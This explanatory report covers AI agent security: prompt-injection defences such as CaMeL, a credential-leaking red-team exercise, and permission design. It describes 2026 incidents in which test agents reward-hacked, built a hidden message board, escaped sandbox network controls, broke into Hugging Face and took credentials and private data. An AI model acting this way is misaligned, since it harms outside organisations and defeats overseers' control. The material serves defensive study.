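Attackers can succeed far more often when they adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that Willison's post summarises, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (tricking a model into producing what its maker forbids). In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attacks had almost never succeeded. Attacks tuned to each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, and participants in a 500-person competition defeated all of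 them. These were research defences, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a commercial product with several layers of defence. But a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a system can withstand someone who keeps trying.

Newer models did better than Opus 4.7, at least in a test that Anthropic paid for. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 injection scenarios that it had withheld from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quoted in August 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in auto mode. In this mode, software approves or blocks the coding agent's actions. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

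The results support a smaller claim. If the true success rate were still 0.1%, all 720 attempts would fail about 49% of the time, so the test can't distinguish these models from Opus 4.7 on single attempts. Attempts within one scenario also resemble each other, so it is more cautious to count the 72 scenarios than the 720 attempts. On that count, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable without making a clean result surprising. Willison said he would love to believe the claim, but he asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. The test also covered coding agents, so it doesn't show that an assistant handling invoices in other software, without auto mode, has the same protection.

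### When the attacker deceives the user

These rates all concern instructions hidden in material that an agent reads during a task. An outsider can also deceive the person who assigns the task. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The employee ran the prompt, which included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

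The agent was hardly a confused deputy here, because the employee was the one who was confused, and the agent used the employee's authority at the employee's request. Anthropic says its defences inside the model check for departures from what the user wants, and this instruction came from the user. It adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It cites no test of that, and some contractors would surely have asked why a setup script needed to send passwords anywhere, but few firms would want to rely on a contractor asking.

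Anthropic concludes that only limits outside the model would have worked, either by blocking the outgoing message or by keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them. The 24 successes in 25 attempts came from running one prompt repeatedly, so they do not give a general success rate for this kind of deception. The exercise also did not measure how many employees would have agreed to run the prompt. Staff had shared the prompt on Slack before someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack, so they added a marker to the thread that would reveal if an agent picked it up.

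### Following the data

Information-flow control supplements ordinary permissions with rules about where each piece of data came from, what it may influence and who may receive it. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

CaMeL starts from an earlier idea of Willison's, which is to divide the work between two models so that the one making the plan never reads untrusted text. If the owner of the firm typed "pay this month's invoice from our paper supplier", it would work roughly like this:

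1. A "privileged" model reads the owner's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program finds the invoice, extracts the order number and amount, looks up the supplier's bank account and prepares the payment. At this stage the model has seen no email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return the requested details in a fixed format.
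4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. It keeps track of those labels when the program uses one value to produce another.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool, the details of the request and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

The fraudster's instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It may corrupt the details that this model returns, but it can't add an action to a program that already exists. Separating the models is not enough on its own, because a correct program can still send money to a false account number. If the firm's policy requires the account number to come from its own supplier records, the interpreter blocks a payment to a number taken from an email, even if neither model detects the fraud.

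The protection is limited by the policy and the interpreter. If the firm's policy lets the assistant take the amount from the invoice, a fraudulent supplier can still overcharge. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python because some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a language designed for security. The paper also explains that CaMeL adds a check that a sandbox lacks. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make the assistant send private data out in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL's policy can check where the contents of that message came from.

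According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks among everyday agent tasks, while maintaining "comparable task performance". But a benchmark average can hide large differences between tasks. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as paying a named supplier's invoice. It doesn't suit an instruction like "Deal with whatever our suppliers have asked for", because the privileged model can't plan the work without knowing what the emails contain. Letting the emails determine the plan would restore the influence over the agent that CaMeL is designed to take away from outsiders.

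CaMeL also checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. If a payment needs an approval that the plan never requests, the agent may do an hour's work before the interpreter refuses the last step. CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every path that execution could take, then uses a model checker, a program that searches such maps for violations of a rule. One of its rules for payments is:

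AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means at every point on every path. The rest of the rule means that if the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. The method can also express rules about order and completion, which CaMeL's separate checks can't naturally express. For instance, a security team could require that every incident ticket is eventually resolved or escalated. When a plan fails, the checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the process reaches the repair limit.

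Under the payment rule, the accounts assistant would have to take the amount from the firm's own record of the order and use the invoice only to find that order. An outsider who sent a dishonest invoice could then at worst cause the firm to pay a real supplier the right amount for the wrong order, or too early.

Stricter checking can block legitimate work. CaMeLoT cannot tell how many times a loop will run, so it considers more possibilities than can actually occur, and Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore block some safe plans. They used policies derived from AgentDojo and workflows from security teams, and report that it can check a broad class of rules. A firm would also want to know how many of its ordinary tasks the checker would reject, which depends on the rules the firm writes.

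Both systems need tools with clear meanings, so they offer little help with an agent that operates a computer by clicking on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point about CaMeL. Both systems also trust the user's request and the output of some tools. If the firm's supplier records already contain a fraudster's account number, the system will wrongly label it "trusted" and allow the payment.

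Trusting the user's request would have been a problem in Anthropic's exercise, because the privileged model would have put the harmful step into its plan. A policy against sending cloud credentials to any outside address could still have blocked that step, no matter who asked for it, but only if someone had written the policy before the employee opened the email.

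## Harm done with access nobody granted

A payment policy or a read-only database account limits an agent only as long as the software enforcing it works. In several incidents in 2026, agents that AI companies were testing entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests, either because the agents got past their limits or because the limits were set up wrongly. The best-documented case is from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

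### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Two models took part in the intrusion, according to OpenAI's technical report: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model the company never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, without internet access or contact with the others. But OpenAI gave the agents shared access to an internal service that supplies software packages, because some tasks require installing software. It also switched off safeguards that normally stop a model from attempting an attack, since they would have hidden what the models could do.

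The behaviour had begun two months earlier, in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent needed files on Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach them through the package service and failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the service asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet.

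OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the package service fail, and OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter limits and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the package service incident had not known how significant the message board was.

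Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, code and internal messaging, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data into public datasets. METR and the research firm Redwood Research, which examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

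The agents also took over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud provider, and used a stranger's account at another service to store stolen credentials and tools. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure, and OpenAI found no damage at the other service beyond the use of the account. On 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

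Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own systems only on 20 July, after an alert about activity in them. Its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

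### A failure of alignment and of security

Greg Otto writes in *OpenAI*, a CyberScoop article on the technical report, that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means that a model pursues what its developers intend. The wording is Otto's, but it fits OpenAI's report, which draws separate lessons for alignment and security.

OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing the task as intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In its review, OpenAI found that agents probed for forbidden resources more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model.

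Tasks that seemed impossible made this worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This doesn't prove that impossibility itself drove the agents to cheat, because they also worked longer on hard tasks and so had more time to find the board. OpenAI reports that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent did.

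METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept their answers as legitimate. Early coverage described the intrusion as a search for the test's answers, but by METR and Redwood's account the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of finding each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer in use did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores. Someone listing the resources that an ExploitGym task required would not have thought of Hugging Face's servers.

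Some agents recognised, in the reasoning they wrote before acting, that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no permission to pass on, so its message was not a real approval. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than a model's explanation when questioned later, though it may not reveal everything that led to the action. Here it suggests that the models' dispositions were inconsistent.

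Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But Hugging Face had still lost control of credentials and private data, whatever the intent.

The limits around the sandbox failed, and OpenAI was slow to notice. It had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so detecting the same incident is a weaker test of them than detecting a new one. An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

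A secure sandbox would have held even agents that tended to cheat, and agents without that tendency would have had little reason to leave the sandbox. Since either could have prevented the intrusion, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame.

### Intrusions from other companies' tests

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one used only inside the company. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

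*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) discusses Anthropic's incidents, access to a Medicare statistics portal, and Google's test incidents at real companies. Parnes is a co-founder of a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. His main concern is how long the affected organisations waited to hear about the incidents, with delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months.

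India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, described more such cases in a critical advisory on 15 October. Several AI companies had told CERT-In that their agents had exceeded their tasks during research and evaluation and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* reports that the agents read business records containing personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that the advisory did not identify the companies or the victims, or give the number of records. Some of these cases may therefore overlap with incidents the companies have announced themselves.

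### Was any of this access given?

Whether someone gave an agent its access depends partly on whose permission was needed. OpenAI was entitled to connect its agents to the internet, although it chose not to. But no change to its own settings could have authorized them to enter Hugging Face's servers, because OpenAI had no right to grant that access.

A company that connects a test to the internet by mistake has carelessly given the agent that access, much as PocketOS left a powerful token where its coding agent could find it. Suppose a tester tells an agent to break into a fictional company's server and forgets to disconnect the test from the internet. If a real company has a server at the same address, the agent may attack it while doing exactly what the tester asked. The real company gave no permission, but a more obedient model would do the same damage, so the remedy is to fix the test.

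It is harder to tell whether access was granted when the victim's credentials are weak. If an organisation accidentally publishes a password, its server will accept that password from anyone, but the organisation has not decided to let everyone in. An overly broad cloud role is closer to a grant, because someone with the authority to set its permissions did so. Even then, the owner presumably meant the role for the organisation's own staff and software.

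It is hardest to say that an agent was given access when it overcame a working barrier. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got around them. These controls were not quite a working barrier, since agents had got past earlier versions in May and June. OpenAI had also deliberately let agents reach the package service from inside the sandbox, and that service had its own internet access and more authority than the agents.

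The Hugging Face case involved all of these except a test that someone had connected by mistake. The agents didn't need a security flaw for the first message board, because they used a shared credential that OpenAI had given them, though nobody expected them to use it in this way. To reach the internet, they had to defeat a barrier. They then found 14 credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public. Those users could have lent out their own accounts, but they had no right to admit anyone to Hugging Face's production servers, which the agents reached by exploiting further flaws. On the most generous reading, the users had carelessly given the agents a few accounts, and the agents obtained the rest of their access themselves.

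### How serious the intrusions were

The agents did less damage at Hugging Face than their access allowed. With full control of a production server and administrator-level access to several groups of machines, they could presumably have deleted or altered a great deal. OpenAI's report describes mainly reading and copying, along with the tools and accounts the agents created to keep going. They also changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but it was never released. OpenAI found no effect on its own products or customers' data.

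This restraint is only mildly reassuring. The agents were looking for information about a scorer, and deleting Hugging Face's data would not have helped them find it. An agent whose task seemed to require a deletion might have used the same access to delete data. And as with Matt Robb's address, nobody can undo the disclosure of the private data the agents copied.

In the Indian cases, CERT-In reported that agents read records but did not report that they altered any. The Anthropic incident in which malicious software ran on 15 systems went further, because running code on a machine changes it and may allow other damage. Counting both simply as "breaches" would hide that difference.

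Two figures on how often agents overstep their limits include the number of attempts, which most incident counts lack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Actions within a run are unlikely to be independent, so the better measure is the share of runs with unsanctioned actions, which is 10 in 122, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

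The other figure is far lower. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The article retells a piece sponsored by a security company, so the number deserves some caution. Both rates could still be right. An unsanctioned action can fall well short of an intrusion, and many of the laboratory's evaluations may have given the model no opportunity to reach anyone else's systems. The lower figure also includes only the incidents the laboratory found.

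### What tests with reduced safeguards reveal about ordinary use

OpenAI says customers do not use its models under the conditions of the July tests. The agents lacked the usual safeguards, worked on tasks that called for attacks, and in some cases could reason for far longer than its products allow. The model mainly responsible was one that only a few employees used. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

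OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction means little without the original rate. If 10% of runs with reduced safeguards led to tampering, one in 1,000 runs with normal safeguards still would. A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks should expect about ten cases. The real number should be much lower because most customers don't ask for attacks, but the experiment didn't measure ordinary work.

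There are also reasons to take the tests seriously. The first attempts to get around the limits, in May, came from agents filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database. Customers' agents also meet missing files, broken links and tasks that nobody can complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, took part in the July intrusion and copied private data, although with reduced safeguards and in a smaller role. A customer's agent often starts with internet access and several valid credentials, so it faces fewer barriers to reaching another organisation.

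The tests are good evidence that current models can do such things, and sometimes will if a task is hard enough and the safeguards are weak, but they give little indication of how often a customer's agent will do so. The PocketOS deletion is more informative about ordinary work, because the agent was a commercial product on a routine task, and it also went looking for a credential when it met an obstacle.

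### Organisations that granted nothing

An AI agent can read a firm's files even if the firm refuses to use AI. *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* points out that access then depends on the firm's own passwords and settings and on how well someone else contains the agent. The firm bears the risk without benefiting from the agent's work. It can't narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off, and it may not know that the agent exists.

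None of the Indian organisations detected the access, according to Mint and ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026). Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*, writes that most were unaware of it. On either account, the victims depended heavily on the AI companies to review their own records and report what they found. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, but it is a technology company and hundreds of agents were attacking it. An agent that quietly reads some files with a valid password is much harder to tell from an employee.

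CERT-In advises AI developers to block all outgoing connections that a task does not need, and to do so in the network instead of by instructing the model. It also advises them to use artificial targets and test credentials, stop a run automatically when it touches an outside system without approval, and notify that system's owner quickly. The advisory separately warns of criminals who use AI agents to do harm deliberately. That is a different problem, because a criminal will not choose to contain an agent or report what it did, but exposed credentials help agents in both cases.

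On 16 October, a day after CERT-In's advisory, three US agencies published ten practices for handling such incidents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which is responsible for cybersecurity and protecting infrastructure. The document uses an executive order's term for AI, "super intelligence", but it applies to today's agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision.

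Several of the practices address what went wrong at OpenAI. Operators should expect agents to find flaws in the controls, restrict network access to an approved list, and decide in advance when to shut a run down. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should approve a start or restart only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. If OpenAI had followed these practices in June and early July, it would have had good reason to stop the run of 27 June and delay the restart of 7 July.

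The practices centre on a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action does not count as uninstructed if the operator or an adversary directed it, which excludes prompt injection. This distinction suits research into why models misbehave, but it matters little to a company whose files an agent has read, and it is hard to apply during an emergency, when nobody yet knows why the agent acted. It is also unclear whether the definition covers the agent that continued after another agent wrote "GO", since the message came from neither the operator nor an outside attacker. The agent that attacks a real server because a tester forgot to close the network might not qualify either.

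Parnes complains that the practices leave victims exposed. The reporting stage does include notifying all affected parties, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT. But the practices are voluntary, so they give an outside organisation no right to be notified. Operators must still meet any reporting duties under other laws. The practices also include sharing details of control incidents with NIST and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate.

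Contracts could fill part of this gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May called for stronger contract terms on incident notification. Such terms would protect an AI company's customers and suppliers, but they usually wouldn't help an organisation whose password an agent happens to find, because such an organisation usually has no contract with the company.

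For such an organisation, a late warning is useful only if the organisation can still find out what happened. CERT-In advises keeping logs for at least 180 days. A firm that deletes its logs after 90 days could still investigate an intrusion it heard about 84 days later, but it would have only six days before the first relevant logs were deleted. If it heard after four months, those logs would be gone, and it would have to rely on the AI company's account of what the agent had read.

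## How to decide which permissions to grant

A firm decides what its own agent may do, though it can't narrow the access of anyone else's. The main principles for choosing permissions date from the 1970s, when many people began sharing computers.

### Principles from 1975

Jerome Saltzer published five design principles in 1974, based on the security of Multics, an early multi-user system, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, extended the list to eight. Three of them bear most directly on permissions:

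- Least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires.
- Complete mediation: the system should check every access to every object against the rules.
- Fail-safe defaults: the system should refuse access unless a rule allows it, instead of allowing access unless a rule forbids it.

Least privilege limits the damage that a mistake can do. Complete mediation applies that limit to every action, since a check at login can't catch what happens an hour later. Fail-safe defaults cover the cases that nobody foresaw by denying anything that hasn't been explicitly allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares them to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. Such defaults also make errors easier to notice. If the administrator forgets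 to allow something that the accounts assistant needs, the work stops and someone complains, whereas if access is allowed by default and he forgets to forbid something, nobody may notice until the assistant does it.

### Why agents strain the principles

Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires. Zhou and Zhang argue that, because an agent chooses its steps as results come in, the first grant has to let it find out what the job requires while still limiting what can follow.

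*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one code repository. If the user connects it with a common type of token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A token limited to this task would be too narrow if the next task were to repair code or involved another repository. A single fixed set of permissions will therefore be too wide for most tasks or too narrow for some.

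Organisations struggled to limit permissions to what was needed long before they used AI agents. Parkinson and his co-authors cite one vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Unlike a fixed script, an agent may start using the permissions it doesn't need.

Complete mediation is also harder, because one action by an agent can set off effects in several tools and outside services, and a check on the original request may not cover them. Fail-safe defaults also block more legitimate actions, because an agent that improvises will often try ones that nobody thought to allow.

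### Five places to narrow access

A firm can narrow an agent's access by limiting the tools it is shown, allowing a particular call only when it is needed, restricting the details of that call, filtering the data that comes back, and limiting the access the agent passes to other agents.

If the accounts assistant has no tool for changing a supplier's bank details, it can't call one when a fraudulent email asks for a change. But hiding the tool removes the permission only if the credential behind the remaining tools doesn't allow the change either. An agent that can run its own code and find a broad token can use that token to contact the service directly, as the agent at PocketOS did.

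A tool call can be permitted but unnecessary. An assistant looking for the total on an invoice needs only one message, and searching all of the owner's correspondence would expose more private information than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield, a system that checks whether each call contributes to the user's task. Passing that check isn't enough to permit a call, because a payment to a fraudster can look highly relevant to an instruction to pay this month's invoices.

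The danger of a payment depends mostly on the recipient and the amount, so some systems check the contents of each call as well as the name of the tool. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, adds that the software should freeze the complete request, check it, and then execute that same request. Otherwise the account number could change between the check and the payment.

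The database may return more than the assistant asked for, such as a customer's address along with an order number. It can leave out the fields that the task doesn't need. What the agent reads can also affect what it should be able to do next. In Silverlock's design, when an agent requests protected data, the software closes the outside connections named in the policy before it releases the data, and keeps them closed for the rest of the task. In his example, an agent fetches a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two of the firm's ledgers, and posts a summary for the finance team. After it reads the protected data, it can no longer contact the processor or the vendor's support desk, but it can still post the summary. Silverlock offers this as a reference design, not a tested system.

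Finally, an agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which should receive only the permissions that part requires. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that an agent can narrow before passing them on but can't widen. This limits what a sub-agent may do, but not how long it may do it. A sub-agent can keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, so whoever withdraws a permission has to withdraw it from every agent that received any part of it.

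### A procedure for granting permissions

Before giving an agent a permission, a firm can work through four steps:

1. List the effects that the permission allows, alone and in combination with the agent's other permissions.
2. Sort those effects by whether anyone could reverse them and by who would bear the loss.
3. Set a cap on the total damage.
4. Set a date or time at which the permission expires.

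Suppose the owner of the small firm wants the accounts assistant to release payments instead of doing it himself. He is also considering letting it update the suppliers' bank details. The payment tool takes account numbers only from the firm's supplier records.

| Permission | Effect to plan for | Can the firm reverse it? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers' emails | Outsiders' text influences the assistant's other actions | Depends on those actions | Depends on those actions |
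| Read the order table | Orders leak, if the assistant has a way to send them out | No, once an outsider has read them | The firm and its suppliers |
| Prepare payments | The owner releases a wrong payment without noticing | Yes, until he releases it | The firm |
| Release payments | Money leaves the account | Only if the bank acts in time | The firm |
| Change bank details | Later payments go to the wrong account | The record, yes; the payments, perhaps not | The firm and the unpaid supplier |

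Listing every combination of permissions soon becomes impractical. Five permissions give 26 combinations of two or more, and 15 give more than 32,000. Starting from the worst losses and working backwards is easier. For a stranger to receive the firm's money, the assistant would have to read an email from him, change a supplier's bank details and release a payment. Taking away any one of those permissions would prevent the loss. Suppliers seldom change banks, so the owner gives up least by continuing to update their bank details himself.

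Sorting by reversibility shows where a later correction could help. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recommend forbidding access, or requiring approval for each use, where nobody could undo its misuse. The column for who bears the loss is needed because a firm that counts only its own losses will grant too much access to data whose disclosure would mainly hurt its suppliers or customers.

A cap has to apply to the total, because a limit of $5,000 on each payment would still let the assistant lose $200,000 in 40 payments. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on accumulated access as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Such limits are hard to enforce partly because requests can arrive at the same time. If $5,000 remains and two payments of $3,000 arrive together, software that checks both before recording either will allow $6,000. Zhou and Zhang note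 that the guarantee of one system with such budgets holds only if it decides requests one at a time.

Expiry addresses permissions that last longer than they are needed. If Crane's token at PocketOS had expired once he finished with the web domains, the agent couldn't have used it. But even a one-minute expiry wouldn't have stopped an agent that was entitled to use the token, because the deletion took only seconds.

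Before renewing an expired permission, the owner can look at how the assistant used it. Silverlock suggests comparing grants that went unused with refusals that caused work to fail, and having a person approve any change. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

### When a cap is worth its cost

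The owner must now choose between letting the assistant release any payment and letting it release up to $5,000 a month, with anything above that going to him for approval. All figures here are invented. The worst loss with full access is $200,000, and checking the payments above the cap costs $400 a month in staff time. For simplicity, we assume that every failure causes the worst possible loss and that failure is equally likely under both arrangements.

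| Monthly chance of failure | Expected cost with full access | Expected cost with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,000 | $25 + $400 = $425 |
| 0.1% | $200 | $5 + $400 = $405 |

Compared with full access, the cap saves $575 a month at the higher failure rate and costs $205 more a month at the lower rate. The two cost the same when the monthly chance of failure is 400 ÷ 195,000, or about 0.2%.

The firm will find it hard to learn whether its failure rate is above or below 0.2%. The chance of a year without a failure is about 94% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one, so a clean year is almost no evidence about which rate is right. If the owner considers both equally likely, the average rate is 0.3%, and the expected monthly cost is $600 with full access and $415 with the cap. He should then choose the cap, even though the lower rate may well be right.

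He might choose it even if he knew the rate was 0.1%. At that rate, full access would carry about a 6% chance of losing $200,000 at least once in five years. If that would bankrupt the firm, an extra $205 a month is a reasonable price for avoiding it, much as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their expected loss. A large company that could absorb the loss has less reason to pay. The chance of failure may also depend on the cap, because a fraudster has more reason to target an assistant that can send him $200,000.

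Full access can also be justified. If the average failure with full access cost $50,000 instead of the full $200,000, the expected loss at the higher failure rate would be $250 a month, which is less than the cost of the staff time the cap requires. The cap also loses much of its value if the owner approves the larger payments without reading them.

### Borrowed permissions

For agents whose tasks vary, Parkinson and colleagues propose combining caps and expiry in what they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner has set. In their example settings, it may borrow permission to read a repository for 60 minutes and permission to change one for 20. Each loan uses some of a budget that refills slowly. When the budget runs out, the agent loses every permission it has borrowed.

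The price depends on what the agent already holds. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3, and changing settings or other people's access 9. The scheme adds up the weights of the borrowed permissions to get a basic price, then multiplies it by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent has already assembled. With Meta's Rule of Two as the forbidden combination, the price is 1.5 times the basic price for an agent that has one of the three properties, and three times for an agent that has two. The scheme never grants the third. Properties count for the whole session, because an agent that has given back access to private data may still have the data in its context.

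The proposal includes a simulated attack in which a planted instruction tells an agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, and loses that access after 11 to 18 minutes. The scheme blocks it from publishing anything, and the owner gets a single request covering the other 22 repositories. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate the rules, so the simulation is not evidence of how the scheme would perform in use. The scheme would also obstruct honest work. For example, moving private code into a public project would need a special exception. The budget limits how long an agent holds access, but a disclosure takes only seconds.

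### Permissions spread across several agents

A firm that checks its agents one by one can miss what they can do together. Suppose the owner doesn't let the accounts assistant change suppliers' bank details, but adds a second agent that answers suppliers' questions and can update those details. The second agent can't make payments, but the assistant relies on the supplier records when it pays, so a fraudster who tricks the second agent into changing an account number can receive money meant for a supplier.

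Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such links before anything goes wrong. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their combined access spans enough of the organisation. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes whatever is permitted to the agents that can be reached from it by following the arrows. The method also covers agents that can't open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. An ordinary permissions review may overlook these agents.

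Parisel measures how much of an organisation two actions span by arranging the organisation's resources in a tree and finding the smallest unit that contains both actions' resources. If that unit lies D levels below the top, the distance is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Two resources that share only the company are at least 1/2 apart, while two in the same department are at most 1/4 apart. The security team chooses the distance above which an arrow counts.

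This distance reflects how widely the access is spread, not how bad the outcome would be, as Parisel acknowledges. In the small firm, the supplier records, the mail and the payments might all belong to one department. A threshold of 1/2 would then leave out the arrow that lets the fraudster get paid. With only a few agents, the owner would do better to draw and examine every arrow. The theory is more useful to a company with hundreds of agents, though Parisel illustrates it with an invented organisation and has not tested it on a real one.

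### How agents choose among their tools

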